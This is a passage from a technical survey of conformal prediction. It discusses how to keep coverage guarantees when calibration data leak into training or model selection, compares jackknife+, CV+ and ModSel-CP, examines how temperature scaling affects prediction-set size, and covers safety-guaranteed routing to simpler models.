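The test requires no labels, so a user can repeat it every day. It also suits agents, for which an unexpected authorisation may matter more than a wrong answer. A nonzero D may reflect better outcomes, and D can be zero even when an answer has become wrong, because the outcome is still "answered". For conformal systems, storing the scores of the permanent requests is also useful, because the scores can reveal a change before any outcome changes.

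If a system switches between a few known versions, the user can compute a separate threshold for each and use the largest one everywhere, as Doula and Mühlhäuser do. Coverage is then at least 90% for every version, but the sets are larger than most versions require. Pooling the calibration scores from all versions gives the right coverage on average over the mixture, but on MMLU-Pro it gave only 68.6% for the low-temperature version. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced another approach, which adjusts the threshold continually as the correct answers come in.

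A user can also leave the rule unchanged and measure its error rate again. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) does this for systems that reveal no probabilities. The user asks the system each question several times, say ten, and takes the most frequent answer. A person then marks that answer right or wrong for 50 to 100 questions. The number of right answers divided by n + 1, where n is the number of questions marked, is the system's reliability level. This level is a guaranteed minimum accuracy on average over the choice of questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano 89.8%. Anyone who switched from the first to the second and kept the old figure would overstate the reliability by about 5 points. Fifty questions may be too few to detect this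 difference, because the measured accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time has a standard deviation of 4.2 points over 50 questions.

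## Training or choosing the predictor on the calibration data

Recomputing the threshold does not restore the guarantee if the new predictor was trained or chosen using the calibration patients. The rank argument requires a scoring function that was fixed before anyone looked at those patients. If the function is fitted to them but not to the new patient, their scores come out too low, and the new patient's score is more likely than theirs to rank near the top.

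### A predictor that memorises the answers

Suppose the hospital trains a network on its 500 calibration patients by mistake, and the network memorises how long each of them stayed. All 500 errors are zero, so the threshold is zero and the interval for a new patient is a single number. The margin of ±0 days makes the network look perfect, but its coverage for new patients is close to zero.

A classifier that has memorised the calibration patients gives their true diseases probabilities close to 1, so the LAC threshold falls close to 0. When the threshold is below 0.5, each prediction set can hold at most one disease, so coverage cannot exceed accuracy. If the classifier is right for 85% of new patients, its sets contain the true disease for at most 85% of them.

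A simple predictor can hide the same mistake. Take an ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, fitted to the n patients who also set the threshold, and suppose that the patient characteristics and the noise are normally distributed. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the typical error is about σ√(1 − p/n) on those patients and σ/√(1 − p/n) on new ones. A threshold that should give 90% coverage then covers a new patient with probability of about

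P(|Z| ≤ 1.645 · (1 − p/n)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For n = 500 this gives:

| Coefficients | Coverage of new patients |
|---|---|
| 5 | 89.7% |
| 50 | 86.1% |
| 250 | 58.9% |
| 450 | 13.1% |

With 500 separate calibration patients, all four regressions would have 90% coverage. The regression with five coefficients loses 0.3 points of coverage when it is calibrated on its training data, much less than the 1.3 points by which coverage ordinarily varies between calibration sets. A hospital could calibrate on its training data for years without noticing the loss, then switch to a more flexible predictor and lose most of its coverage. The regression with 450 coefficients also looks the most accurate of the four on the patients it was fitted to, where its errors are a tenth as large as on new patients.

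### Calibration examples that a pretrained model has seen

With a pretrained model, the overlap may not be the user's doing. A language model trained on text from the web may have seen a public set of exam questions along with the answers. Suppose that it has memorised m of the n calibration questions, that their scores all lie below the threshold, and that the questions it will face in use are new to it. The threshold is the k-th smallest score overall, so it is only the (k − m)-th smallest among the n − m questions that the model has not seen. By the rank argument, the miss rate on new questions is

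(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1 − m),

which is roughly α divided by the unseen share. With 500 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the miss rate is 11.1% if the model has memorised 50 of them, 19.9% if it has memorised 250, and 49.5% if it has memorised 400.

Testing on more questions from the same public set does not reveal the problem. If the user splits the set at random after the model is trained, memorised questions are equally common in the calibration and test parts. The two parts are therefore exchangeable, and measured coverage is about the promised 90%. But if half the questions are memorised, this is an average of 100% coverage on those and 80% on the rest, and coverage on new questions is only 80%.

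This can also distort a comparison between a small classifier trained only on the hospital's records and a large pretrained model. The large model's prediction sets may be small because it is better or because it memorized the answers. The safest calibration examples are private ones that the developer never received, or ones written after the developer finished collecting training data.

### Reusing the data without the bias

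Setting patients aside for calibration leaves fewer for training. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) compares three methods that use every patient for both training and calibration, but these methods require training the predictor repeatedly.

In **full conformal prediction**, the hospital adds the new patient to the data with each candidate length of stay y in turn, retrains the predictor on all n + 1 patients and computes all n + 1 errors. The prediction set includes y if the new patient's error is no higher than the k-th smallest. If the order of the data doesn't affect training, the errors are exchangeable again and coverage is at least 1 − α. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar procedure turns any forecasting method that is calibrated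 on its own training data into a band of forecasts guaranteed to contain a calibrated one for new data.

A memorising predictor now fails in the opposite direction. It exactly fits whatever stay we suppose for the new patient, so all n + 1 errors are zero. Every candidate therefore enters the set, which gives 100% coverage but an infinitely wide interval.

**Jackknife+** avoids retraining for every candidate. For each patient i, the hospital trains a predictor on the other n − 1 patients and records its error Rᵢ on the one left out. Each predictor then makes a prediction μᵢ for the new patient. The interval runs from the k-th largest value of μᵢ − Rᵢ to the k-th smallest value of μᵢ + Rᵢ. With nine patients and α = 0.1, these are the lowest μᵢ − Rᵢ and the highest μᵢ + Rᵢ. Memorisation does not shrink the recorded errors, because each predictor is tested on a patient it did not train on.

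The proven coverage is only 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target, although Bian and Barber note that the method typically achieves about 1 − α in practice. A hospital that needs a 90% guarantee has to run the method at α = 0.05 and accept wider intervals. With 500 patients, it also has to train 500 predictors.

**CV+**, the cross-validation version, leaves out a whole group of patients at a time, so five groups require only five rounds of training. The guarantee becomes 1 − 2α − √(2/n), which is 73.7% for 500 patients and a 90% target.

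All three methods suit predictors that take little compute to train. They don't help with a large pretrained model, because the user cannot retrain it without the relevant examples.

### When coverage depends on the training algorithm

These guarantees are averages over data sets, and as mentioned above, full conformal prediction can have zero coverage after an unlucky draw of the data. Bian and Barber show how common such draws can be, both for that method and for jackknife+. For any data distribution in which no single input has positive probability, they construct a training algorithm, indifferent to the order of the data, for which the miss rate is at least 1 − 1/n² with probability at least

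α − 6√(ln n / n).

The construction for full conformal prediction divides all possible patients into many equally common types and numbers the types around a dial, like the hours on a clock. The algorithm adds up the type numbers of all its training patients, wrapping around the dial as needed. To make a prediction for one patient, it subtracts that patient's type number from the total. If the result lies in a marked section covering just under a tenth of the dial, the algorithm predicts an extremely large value; otherwise it predicts zero.

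For a new patient, the subtraction leaves the sum over the original n patients. In almost one data set in ten, that sum lies in the marked section, and every future patient gets the absurd prediction. Only about a tenth of the original patients get it, because subtracting their different numbers spreads the results around the dial. The threshold therefore stays small, and the intervals miss nearly every future patient. In the remaining data sets, coverage is close to 100%, which brings the average up to 90%.

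For α = 0.1 and a million patients, the formula implies that at least 7.8% of data sets are this bad. It gives no useful bound below about 38,000 patients, and nobody would use such an algorithm. It is more worrying that both methods can also fail in a less artificial case, plain linear regression with about as many variables as patients. Bian and Barber found this in simulations, as Liang and Barber (2023) recount in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*.

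CV+ does have a guarantee for the data set in hand. With m patients in each of K groups, the miss rate is at most

2α + √(2 ln(K/δ) / m)

with confidence at least 1 − δ. Once training on the other groups is finished, the errors within a group are independent of one another, just as in split conformal prediction. The bound is loose, though. With five groups of 2,000 patients, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, it is 26.3%.

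#### What stability adds

Liang and Barber prove that full conformal prediction and jackknife+ regain a guarantee of this kind if the training algorithm is stable, meaning that extra training data hardly change its predictions. (This is different from the stability used above for losses that are not monotone, which concerns the choice of λ.) Let β be the average change in the prediction for a new patient when m further patients join a training set of n − 1. If one widens the jackknife+ interval by γ at each end, its miss rate is below

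α + 3√( ln(1/δ) / (2 · min(n, m)) ) + 2 · (2β/γ)^(1/3)

with probability at least 1 − 3δ − (2β/γ)^(1/3).

The proof uses a hypothetical test set of m additional patients, whose miss rate is close to the true one only if m is large. The algorithm therefore has to be stable when many patients are added, not just one. However, Liang and Barber show that stability against a single addition is enough as the sample grows.

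The result matters more in theory than as a practical guarantee. Suppose n and m are both 10,000, the additional patients change the average prediction by a thousandth of a day, and the hospital widens the interval by a day at each end. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that the miss rate is below about 40% with a probability of at least 84%.

Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, is known to be stable, and so is bagging, which averages predictors trained on random resamples. Most modern algorithms are too complex to be proved stable. Liang and Barber cite a proof that no assumption-free test can certify stability with much more power than guessing, so testing does not solve the problem. A hospital that replaces ridge regression with a deep network under jackknife+ keeps the average guarantee of 1 − 2α but may lose any assurance about its own data set,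 whereas under split conformal prediction it would keep both kinds of guarantee.

### Picking the predictor with the smallest sets

Calibration data can also leak into the predictor through selection. Suppose the hospital has L finished networks, none trained on the calibration patients. It computes a threshold for each from the same 500 patients and installs the network with the smallest sets. A threshold that is too low by chance gives smaller sets, so the hospital is likely to pick a network with such a threshold.

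How much coverage this costs depends on how similar the networks are. If they are equally good and make independent errors, the coverage of the chosen one is the lowest of L draws from the Beta law. Yang and Kuchibhotla proved a general lower bound for independent data in 2024, which Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026) restate in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ( √(½ ln(2L)) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n ) / √n.

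For α = 0.1, the two calculations give:

| Calibration patients | Predictors | Average coverage, independent errors | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 85.1% | 75.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 81.3% | 71.3% |
| 500 | 10 | 87.9% | 83.2% |
| 500 | 100 | 86.4% | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 87.5% | 83.9% |

Real candidate predictors usually share many of their errors, which makes the loss of coverage smaller. Liang and colleagues simulated data with 300 variables and fitted each candidate by ridge regression on a random tenth of the variables. With 100 calibration examples, the selected predictor's coverage was 89.9% with two candidates, 85.9% with 50 and 82.8% with 800.

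L should include every version anyone tried on the calibration data, including each prompt, training checkpoint or setting. L also grows if a hospital tests a new predictor on the same patients every year and keeps whichever gives smaller sets. This problem is separate from the error budget for repeated replacements. Choosing α after looking at the sets is also selection, and *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) corrects for it with thresholds that are valid for all values of α at once.

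Raising the target coverage until the bound guarantees 90% does not work with 100 calibration examples. Even with two candidates, the required α is negative, so the interval has to be infinite.

### Including the new patient in the selection

Liang and colleagues' method, ModSel-CP, applies the idea of full conformal prediction to the selection alone. For each candidate answer y, it takes four steps:

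1. Add the new patient to the calibration set, with y as the answer.
2. For each predictor, find the threshold from all n + 1 scores and the average size of the resulting sets.
3. Select the predictor with the smallest sets.
4. Keep y if its score under that predictor is no higher than the predictor's threshold.

The selection now uses all n + 1 patients in the same way, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α under exchangeability, no matter how many predictors are compared. None of the predictors has to be retrained.

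When the score is the absolute error, ModSel-CP can use a shortcut. Suppose predictor A has the lowest threshold, with a 451st smallest error of 2.0 days. Predictor B's 451st smallest error is 2.1 days and its 450th is 1.9. If B's error on the new patient were small, B's threshold would drop to 1.9 days, below A's, so B remains a candidate. A third predictor, whose 450th smallest error is 2.6 days, is ruled out because its threshold cannot fall below A's. ModSel-CP then puts A's margin of 2.0 days around the predictions of both A and B and combines the two intervals. If A predicts 11 days and B predicts 12, the result is 9 to 14 days, compared with 9 to 13 for A alone.

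The correction widens the intervals only slightly when the leading predictors agree, but it can widen them noticeably when the predictors are closely matched and disagree. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulations, the ModSel-CP intervals had an average width of 13.66, while splitting the calibration data between selection and calibration gave 12.61. A variant that leaves out one calibration example at a time gave 12.58, but it is harder to compute.

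### Choosing a different predictor for each patient

ModSel-CP looks for the predictor with the smallest sets on average. A hospital might prefer to use one predictor for children and another for adults, or simply to take whichever set is smallest for the patient at hand. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, make this valid by adding controlled randomness to the choice. Their basic method, MinSE, works as follows for K predictors:

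1. Give each predictor its own threshold at a stricter target level α′.
2. Before seeing the new patient, fix a starting probability for each predictor, such as 1/K.
3. Compare the K sets for the new patient. Give the smallest set as much probability as possible, then the next smallest, without raising any predictor above e^η times its starting probability.
4. Draw one predictor at random from these probabilities and return its set.

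Each predictor's chance of selection is at most e^η times its starting probability, whatever the sets look like. If each predictor's sets have a target miss rate of α′, the miss rate after selection is therefore at most e^η · α′. With ten predictors that start at 10% each and e^η = 2, each can be selected with probability at most 20%, and the method draws from the five smallest sets. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% after selection then requires a target of 5% for each predictor. Always taking the smallest of the ten sets would require a target of 1%.

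The method does best when the predictors have different strengths. In one constructed example, the answer is the absolute value of x plus noise, and the two predictors output x and −x, so each is accurate on half of the inputs. Either predictor alone gave intervals about 30% wider on average than MinSE.

The bound allows for the worst case and is often too cautious. Hegazy and colleagues therefore offer a second method, Recal, which divides the calibration data into two parts. It uses one part to estimate set sizes and define the selection rule. It then applies the rule to every patient in the other part and ranks each patient's score among the scores of the predictor selected for that patient. Sorting these ranks gives a single cut-off rank, which sets the threshold of whichever predictor the rule selects for a new patient. Recal guarantees the full 1 − α coverage.

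Hegazy and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data and on three public data sets covering abalone, Californian house prices and bicycle hire. They first trained each predictor on only part of the input space, which favours choosing a predictor for each case. MinSE's coverage exceeded the 90% target, while Recal and ModSel-CP came close to it. Recal had the shortest intervals throughout in this setup. When every predictor was trained on the whole input space, Recal was competitive on the public data but slightly worse than its rivals on the simulated data, and MinSE's intervals were longer than theirs.

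On electricity prices, a version for sequential data missed about as many true values as an earlier method that weights predictors only by past performance (9.6% against 9.4%), but its intervals were less than half as long on average (0.32 against 0.69). This experiment also favoured fast adaptation, because the competing forecasters switched models every 50 steps.

### Selecting on separate data

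A simple alternative is to select the predictor on one part of the labelled data and compute its threshold on the rest. Liang and colleagues compared an even split with ModSel-CP and with no correction, using 200 candidate predictors and a 90% coverage target. Each table cell gives coverage, then interval width relative to the best single predictor.

| Labelled examples | No correction | ModSel-CP | Even split |
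|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.1%, 0.85 | 89.9%, 1.07 | 92.0%, 1.19 |
| 100 | 85.5%, 0.94 | 90.4%, 1.07 | 90.4%, 1.12 |
| 200 | 86.7%, 0.96 | 89.3%, 1.05 | 89.8%, 1.08 |
| 600 | 89.8%, 1.00 | 90.1%, 1.01 | 89.9%, 1.02 |

With 50 examples, the split intervals are 12% wider than those of ModSel-CP. Rounding accounts for part of the difference, since having 25 calibration examples raises the expected coverage to 24/26, or 92.3%. With 600 examples, the difference is 1%. On a public protein-structure data set, with 400 candidates and 500 labelled examples, the average width was 14.18 for ModSel-CP and 14.44 for the split, and both covered about 90%. Without correction, coverage was 88.1%. In a classification test with 14 candidates and 150 examples, the split gave slightly smaller sets than ModSel-CP.

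ModSel-CP is therefore most useful when labels are scarce. A hospital with several hundred labelled patients loses little by splitting them, and it may already have a separate tuning set that it can also use to choose among its networks. Splitting also gives a stronger guarantee, because ModSel-CP's theorem guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. When the threshold is computed on patients not used to tune or choose the network, its coverage follows the Beta law, so the hospital can certify the coverage of the one system it installs.

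## What a miscalibrated predictor changes

Suppose the hospital chose its new network without looking at the calibration patients and recomputed the threshold from the network's own scores. Coverage does not suffer if the network is still overconfident, because the rank argument doesn't require accurate probabilities. Overconfidence can only change which answers enter the sets, and only if it changes the order of the scores.

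### Transformations that leave every set unchanged

Let q be the threshold, the k-th smallest calibration score, and let g be a strictly increasing function. If we replace every score s with g(s), both for the calibration patients and for each candidate answer of a new patient, the scores keep their order, so the new threshold is g(q). A candidate enters the new set when g(s) ≤ g(q), which happens exactly when s ≤ q, so every patient gets the same set as before.

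For example, the hospital could use −ln p as its score instead of 1 − p. The threshold would change from 0.85 to 1.90, but the sets would still contain every disease with a probability of at least 0.15.

The function has to be strictly increasing. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) states the result for any function that never decreases, which is too general. A constant function never decreases, but it gives every label the same score, so every set contains every label. Rounding has a milder effect. If the hospital rounds all LAC scores up to one decimal place, the threshold of 0.85 becomes 0.9, and diseases with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.15 also enter the sets.

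It also has to be the same function for every input, as *On training locally adaptive CP* (2023) points out. Suppose the hospital predicts the length of a stay and its likely spread, and divides each error by that spread to get the score. If the predictor halves the spread for everyone, all scores double, the threshold doubles and the intervals stay the same. If it halves the spread only for elderly patients, their intervals become too narrow and everyone else's too wide. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), which puts margins around objects in street scenes, correcting the predicted spreads made the margins slightly sharper and did not affect coverage.

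A function that differs between inputs can also be useful. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (Laplante, 2026) replaces each score with the probability that the true answer for that input would score no higher. In one example, the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the errors have an exponential distribution with mean 1/(x + 1). A single threshold of about 1.6 covers 90% of cases overall, but 80% at x = 0 and 96% at x = 1. With the new score, coverage is 90% at every x. In practice one has to estimate the distribution of the scores, and conditional coverage depends on how accurate that estimate is, though marginal coverage holds even if the estimate is poor.

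### Temperature scaling with two classes and with more

With two classes, a temperature T turns each LAC score s into

g(s) = s^(1/T) / ( s^(1/T) + (1 − s)^(1/T) ).

This function is strictly increasing and is the same for both labels and all patients, so temperature scaling cannot change any LAC set when there are two classes, as in the kidney-disease study above. Platt scaling, which rescales the logit and adds a constant, can change the sets because the constant raises the probability of one class and lowers that of the other.

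With more than two classes, the probability of a label after temperature scaling depends on all the logits of the input. For example, a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| | Probabilities before | Top probability before | Top probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Second patient | 0.52, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

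After temperature scaling, the second patient's top disease has the higher LAC score instead of the lower one. The order of diseases within each patient stays the same, so temperature scaling never affects which disease enters a set first, only how far down each patient's list the set extends.

### Better calibration, larger sets

Until 2024, researchers often applied temperature scaling before the conformal step without testing whether it helped. Two studies that year found that it usually makes APS and RAPS sets larger.

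Dabah and Tirer fitted the temperature on one part of the data, computed the thresholds on another and repeated this for 100 random splits. All their networks were overconfident, so the fitted temperatures were above 1. The table gives average set sizes before and after scaling, at a target coverage of 90%. The last column gives the average gap between coverage under APS and 90%, in percentage points, for the 5% of classes with the largest gaps.

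| Data and network | Temperature | LAC | APS | RAPS | Worst classes, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

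Marginal coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target throughout. LAC sets hardly changed. APS sets grew, by 72% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, but coverage became more even across classes. The growth was spread over many images rather than caused by a few extreme ones. About a third of the CIFAR-100 images got larger sets, half kept the same size, and the few sets that shrank did so by much less than the others grew.

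Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, tried six calibration methods on a ResNet50 for CIFAR-100. All six reduced the ECE, from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%, but they also enlarged the APS sets from 4.91 labels to between 6.69 and 12.5, and the RAPS sets from 2.56 to between 3.58 and 10.2. The largest increases came from label smoothing and mixup, which act during training and produce a different network, so better calibration may not be the only cause. The other four methods adjust a trained network, and APS sets still grew by 36% to 58% with them. For LAC, Xi and colleagues found no clear relation between calibration and set size.

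Later papers report effects in the same direction. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, 2024) found the same effect in large pretrained vision models. *LATA* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.6 to 1.4 in models that combine medical images and text, and found that APS and RAPS sets grew with the temperature while LAC sets changed little. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) found that sharper probabilities shrink adaptive sets.

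### Why flatter probabilities enlarge APS sets

Both 2024 studies prove that, for every input, a higher temperature lowers the summed probabilities used as APS scores. The threshold therefore falls too, so a new patient's prediction set grows only if that patient's sums fall further than the threshold does.

This tends to happen because a hard case sets the threshold. With 90% coverage, that calibration example scores higher than nearly nine tenths of the others, usually because the network spread its probabilities over several labels. Those probabilities are already fairly flat, so a higher temperature changes them less than it changes a confident prediction. Suppose a hard patient has probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, with the true disease ranked third, and sets the threshold both before and after scaling. A typical patient has 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

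| Temperature | Sums, hard patient | Threshold | Sums, typical patient | Typical patient's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.75, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90, 0.96, 0.99, 1.00 | one disease |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.65, 0.88, 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.65, 0.81, 0.93, 1.00 | two diseases |

The threshold falls by 0.07, but the typical patient's second sum falls by 0.15 and drops below it.

This mechanism also explains why the CIFAR-10 sets barely changed. The network classifies 94.6% of the images correctly, so the top label alone is nearly enough for 90% coverage at any temperature.

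#### The effect is not a law

Neither 2024 study proves that prediction sets always grow with the temperature. Dabah and Tirer's analysis covers only small changes around a hard case. Xi and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the average set size falls with the temperature, but the size itself can rise while the bound falls.

At very high temperatures, the sets have to shrink again. All probabilities approach 1/K, where K is the number of labels, so the APS score depends almost entirely on a label's rank. Every image therefore gets nearly the same number of labels. Dabah and Tirer's ResNet50 has the true class among its top five labels for 95.4% of CIFAR-100 images, so in the limit, 90% coverage requires at most five labels, compared with 9.14 at the calibrated temperature.

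*Conformal Correction for Efficiency May Be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) found this pattern in experiments. As the temperature rose, APS sets on CIFAR-100 first grew and then shrank, while those on Cora-ML, a collection of linked research papers with far fewer classes, only shrank. When the researchers kept training a CIFAR-100 model after its accuracy had levelled off, its predictions became more certain, but the average set grew from 17.3 labels to 58.6.

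In Xi and colleagues' tests with extremely low temperatures, between 0.12 and 0.20, the computer rounded many small probabilities to zero. Labels far down the list then have the same score, and if the threshold equals that score, all of them enter the set. Sets became larger and coverage rose above the target.

Calibration does not in itself make the sets larger. They grew here because the networks were overconfident, and correcting this flattened their probabilities. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which should usually make its APS sets smaller. Methods that go beyond a single temperature can also help. *JUCAL* (2026) adjusts separately for noise in the answers and for uncertainty about the model itself, and its conformal sets were as small as those of its competitors or smaller. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) states the common view that set size depends on the classifier's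 accuracy and calibration, which is a reasonable rough guide, but a lower ECE does not guarantee smaller sets.

A user who cares only about set size can tune the temperature, but this amounts to choosing a predictor and requires data separate from the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) tried five temperatures on the calibration set itself and kept 0.1, which gave the smallest sets at a coverage of 89.7%. With only five candidates the bias is probably small, but the standard guarantee no longer applies.

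### Routing inputs to a simpler model

Some systems use a score to decide which inputs to accept, rather than which labels to include. Here too, the order of the scores matters more than their calibration. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) studies when a simple model can replace a stronger one. The strong model is a random forest of 1,500 decision trees, and the simple one is a single tree. An input is safe if the simple model's error exceeds the strong model's by no more than a tolerance τ. Before either model runs, a third model, the gate, estimates the probability that the input is safe. If that estimate is above a threshold, the input goes to the simple model.

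The user picks α, the largest acceptable share of unsafe inputs among those routed to the simple model, and δ, the allowed probability of exceeding α. For each threshold, Uddin and colleagues compute an exact binomial upper bound on the unsafe share from about 300 calibration examples. They use the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α, because it routes the most inputs to the simple model.

They ran this on 35 data sets, then recalibrated the gate's probabilities in three ways and recomputed the threshold each time. The averages below are for τ = 1 and α = 20%.

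| Recalibration of the gate | ECE | Inputs routed | Unsafe among those routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 44.6% | 9.1% |
| Beta calibration | 0.060 | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.071 | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.048 | 39.8% | 7.2% |

Recalibration cut calibration error by about two thirds or more, and the share of routed inputs fell slightly. Uddin and colleagues suggest that the gate had been overconfident about borderline inputs, and that recalibration lowered their scores enough to exclude them. This cannot be the reason if the recalibration was strictly increasing, because the threshold would have moved with the scores and the same inputs would have passed.

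Isotonic regression can change the result because it fits a step function, which gives many inputs the same score. For the other two methods, the fit most likely failed on a few data sets. If the gate ranks inputs worse than chance on the data used for recalibration, the fitted curve can be flat or slope downward. A single data set that went from routing 88% of its inputs to routing none would lower the average by 2.5 points. Two different methods gave exactly 42.1%, which also suggests that the change comes from a few data sets rather than a general effect.

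#### When safe routing is possible

Let π be the share of all inputs that are safe. For a given threshold, let TPR be the share of safe inputs that the gate routes to the simple model, and FPR the share of unsafe ones. The unsafe share among the routed inputs is

(1 − π) · FPR / ( (1 − π) · FPR + π · TPR ).

Requiring this to be at most α and rearranging gives Uddin and colleagues' feasibility condition:

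TPR / FPR ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

At τ = 2, 82% of inputs were safe on average. For α = 20%, the gate then has to route safe inputs at at least 0.88 times the rate of unsafe ones, so even routing everything meets the target. At τ = 1, 74% were safe and the required ratio is 1.4. At τ = −1, an input is safe only if the simple model beats the strong one by a clear margin. Only 16% were safe, and the required ratio is 21. No threshold achieved that, so the method routed nothing.

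TPR and FPR depend only on how the gate ranks the inputs, and it ranked them poorly. At τ = 1, a randomly chosen safe input scored higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A perfect gate would have routed 74% of the inputs instead of 44.6%, and improving the probabilities without changing the ranking could not close that gap.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, reach the same conclusion for classifiers that can decline to answer. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but hardly changed how well the classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging five independently trained networks helped most, because it changed the ranking. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) starts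 from the related problem that predictions with the same calibrated confidence can still differ in risk. For example, if a model assigns 80% confidence to its predictions for two equally large groups of patients, and 95% are correct in one group and 65% in the other, the confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the two groups.

#### Does the routing guarantee hold?

Uddin and colleagues state that the unsafe share exceeds α with probability at most δ, and they cite fixed sequence testing as the reason. But their search starts with the riskiest threshold, which routes everything, and continues past every failure until some threshold passes. Fixed sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, as explained above for general risks. The confusion may have come from wording like that of Angelopoulos and colleagues, who write that the search stops "upon the first acceptance",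 meaning the first acceptance of the hypothesis that a setting is unsafe.

A simple case shows that the guarantee does not follow. Let α = 20% and δ = 10%, and suppose that slightly more than 20% of inputs are unsafe and that the gate's scores are pure noise. Every threshold misses the target, so the method should route nothing at least 90% of the time. A threshold passes if it routes 11 calibration inputs and all are safe, which happens about 8.6% of the time. A threshold also passes if it routes 18 inputs and at most one is unsafe, and the chance that at least one of these two thresholds passes is 13.5%. The chance rises to about 21%, twice the 10% limit, when we count all thresholds that route up to 38 calibration inputs, and including the remaining thresholds can only raise it.

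In the experiments, the unsafe share on test data exceeded the target in 36% of cases at α = 5%, 21% at α = 10%, 12% at α = 20% and 7% at α = 30%, compared with a δ of 10%. Uddin and colleagues attribute the high rates to the small number of routed calibration inputs, which makes the upper bound loose, but a loose bound should make violations rarer. The guarantee may still have held, because the figures leave out every case in which the method routed nothing, and those count as successes. The unsafe share in a small test sample can also exceed the target by chance.

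Either remedy from the section on general risks would work here. The search can start at a strict threshold chosen in advance, or it can use the Bonferroni correction. With 300 thresholds, the correction raises the size of the smallest group that can pass from 11 safe inputs to 36. The finding about calibration holds with either remedy because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The routing study also tested a method that fails for a different reason. It predicts how much worse the simple model will do, adds a conformal margin and routes the input if the total is below τ. The margin is valid on average over all inputs, but not over the ones the method selects, which tend to be those where the prediction is too low. As a result, at α = 20%, the unsafe share exceeded the target in 56% of the cases with a linear predictor and in 72% with a more flexible one.

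### Decisions that need accurate probabilities

Confidence calibration matters when someone uses the probabilities themselves. Suppose leaving a disease untreated is four times as harmful as treating a healthy patient. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If an overconfident network outputs 5% for patients whose real risk is 25%, a hospital using this threshold will wrongly leave them untreated, and the conformal step cannot correct this.

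The probabilities reported alongside a prediction set can also matter. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May Be at Odds with Entropy* compares two possible sets for a patient. One contains diabetes and asthma, with probabilities of 0.4 each. The other contains diabetes, asthma and stroke, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The second set is larger, but diabetes is clearly the most likely diagnosis in it. A doctor can rely on that only if the 0.6 is accurate.

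Calibration also matters when no labelled data are available to compute a threshold. With a perfectly calibrated gate, a user could route every input whose probability of being safe is at least 80%, and on average at most 20% of those inputs would be unsafe. Without calibration, the error rate of such a cut-off is unknown. When Uddin and colleagues routed every input with a score of at least 0.5, the unsafe share exceeded a 20% target in 74% of cases.

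A system that declines some inputs may need accurate probabilities only for the ones it accepts. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) calls this selective calibration. If a predictor is well calibrated for patients with complete records and badly calibrated for the rest, accepting only complete records gives reliable probabilities without changing the predictor.

Some users also measure uncertainty by the size of a prediction set, for example to judge a new blood test by how much it shrinks the sets. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, relate this reduction to the information the test adds, but only up to error terms for the finite calibration set and the model. With a poor model, the sets may shrink a lot or a little for reasons unrelated to the test.

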